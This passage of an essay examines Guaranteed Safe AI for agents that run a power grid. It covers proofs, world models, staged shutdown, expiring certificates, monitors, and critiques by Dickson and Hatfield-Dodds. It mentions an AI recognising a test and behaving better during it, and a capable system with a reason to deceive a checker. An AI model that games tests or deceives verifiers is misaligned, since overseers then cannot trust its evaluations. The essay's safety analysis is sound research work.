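Unlike a mechanical part, an AI system might recognise a test and behave better during it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this hard to rule out by testing alone. This is a good argument for proofs, because a proof covers every situation in the world model, whether or not the system recognises a test. But the parties would still rely on observed behaviour to estimate a harm rate and to decide whether the first few hundred agents had returned safely.

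Handing over a power grid may not be safe in the way that parking an aircraft usually is. At the middle rate in the table, the agents together have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm each hour. If an understaffed control room had a 5 in 10,000 chance, stopping the agents would increase the danger. Entering fallback mode could also destabilize the grid if all 30,000 agents did it at once, so the order might have to go out one district at a time.

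Competition is less of a concern within one grid, because no competitor can take over its lines during a stoppage. But the developer may have sold the same agents to a neighbouring region whose parties have not adopted C. Pauses declared by AI developers have bound only the company that declared them. Grid regulators could copy the agreement that let the FAA match EASA's A320 order on the same day.

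### Whether anyone can write the specification

The procedure assumes that the parties can describe the grid and its dangers mathematically. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can do this for the most serious AI threats. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that models of the physical world are only approximations. Engineers verified the software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but that could not guarantee a safe landing. Despite heavy investment, self-driving cars still come without proofs that they will not crash.

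Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the framework merely moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches reality and that the verifier is sound. He would rather they spent the time analysing threats directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be imprecise and still be sound. For example, it might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact value. Similarly, a grid model does not need to forecast every household's demand if the verifier can prove that S holds for any demand within a given range. The paper concedes that such proofs are a poor fit for chatbots but says they are a good fit for electrical grids, because engineers understand the science. It also argues that short-term proofs are enough if a backup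 controller can always recover from any state the main controller puts the system in.

This reply works well for quantities that the model includes. It works less well for the fire, because a wide range for demand does not help if the model omits breaker temperature. The proposed safeguard, a monitor that compares predictions with observations, would detect the problem only if a sensor measured something related to it.

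Another limit would remain even with a perfect world model. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no set of machine-checkable rules can certify every program that will never perform a forbidden action. A monitor can still catch every violation. If the guarantee only has to cover a fixed period, every program can be checked, but in the worst case the check takes about as long as running the program for that period.

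For the grid, this favours certificates that expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. The parties could also accept only agents designed to be easy to check, though this would exclude some safe ones. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty comes mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. This is more reassuring for ordinary software than for a capable AI system with a reason to deceive.

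Research has advanced faster on software than on the physical world. *Specula* (2026) combined AI-written specifications with automated checking and found 249 bugs in 48 software systems, 207 of them new. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs that the researchers reported. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the competition included problems in which every property has a hidden violation, so a verifier that reports success probably has a bug.

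World models are further behind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research priority, but notes that sound models of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse and that detect departures from a specification. It cites only early results for parts of this idea.

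ARIA's updated thesis of May 2026 says that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and proposes using AI to search for certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. One example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the grid. If the number keeps falling until the grid reaches a safe resting state, the grid is stable, and a small checker can confirm this without repeating the search.

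In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency would stop funding specialised AI for this work because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved £18 million to verification tools and now focuses its applications on cybersecurity. In its 2024 plan, ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but by May 2026 it considered a timely international consensus on this less likely.
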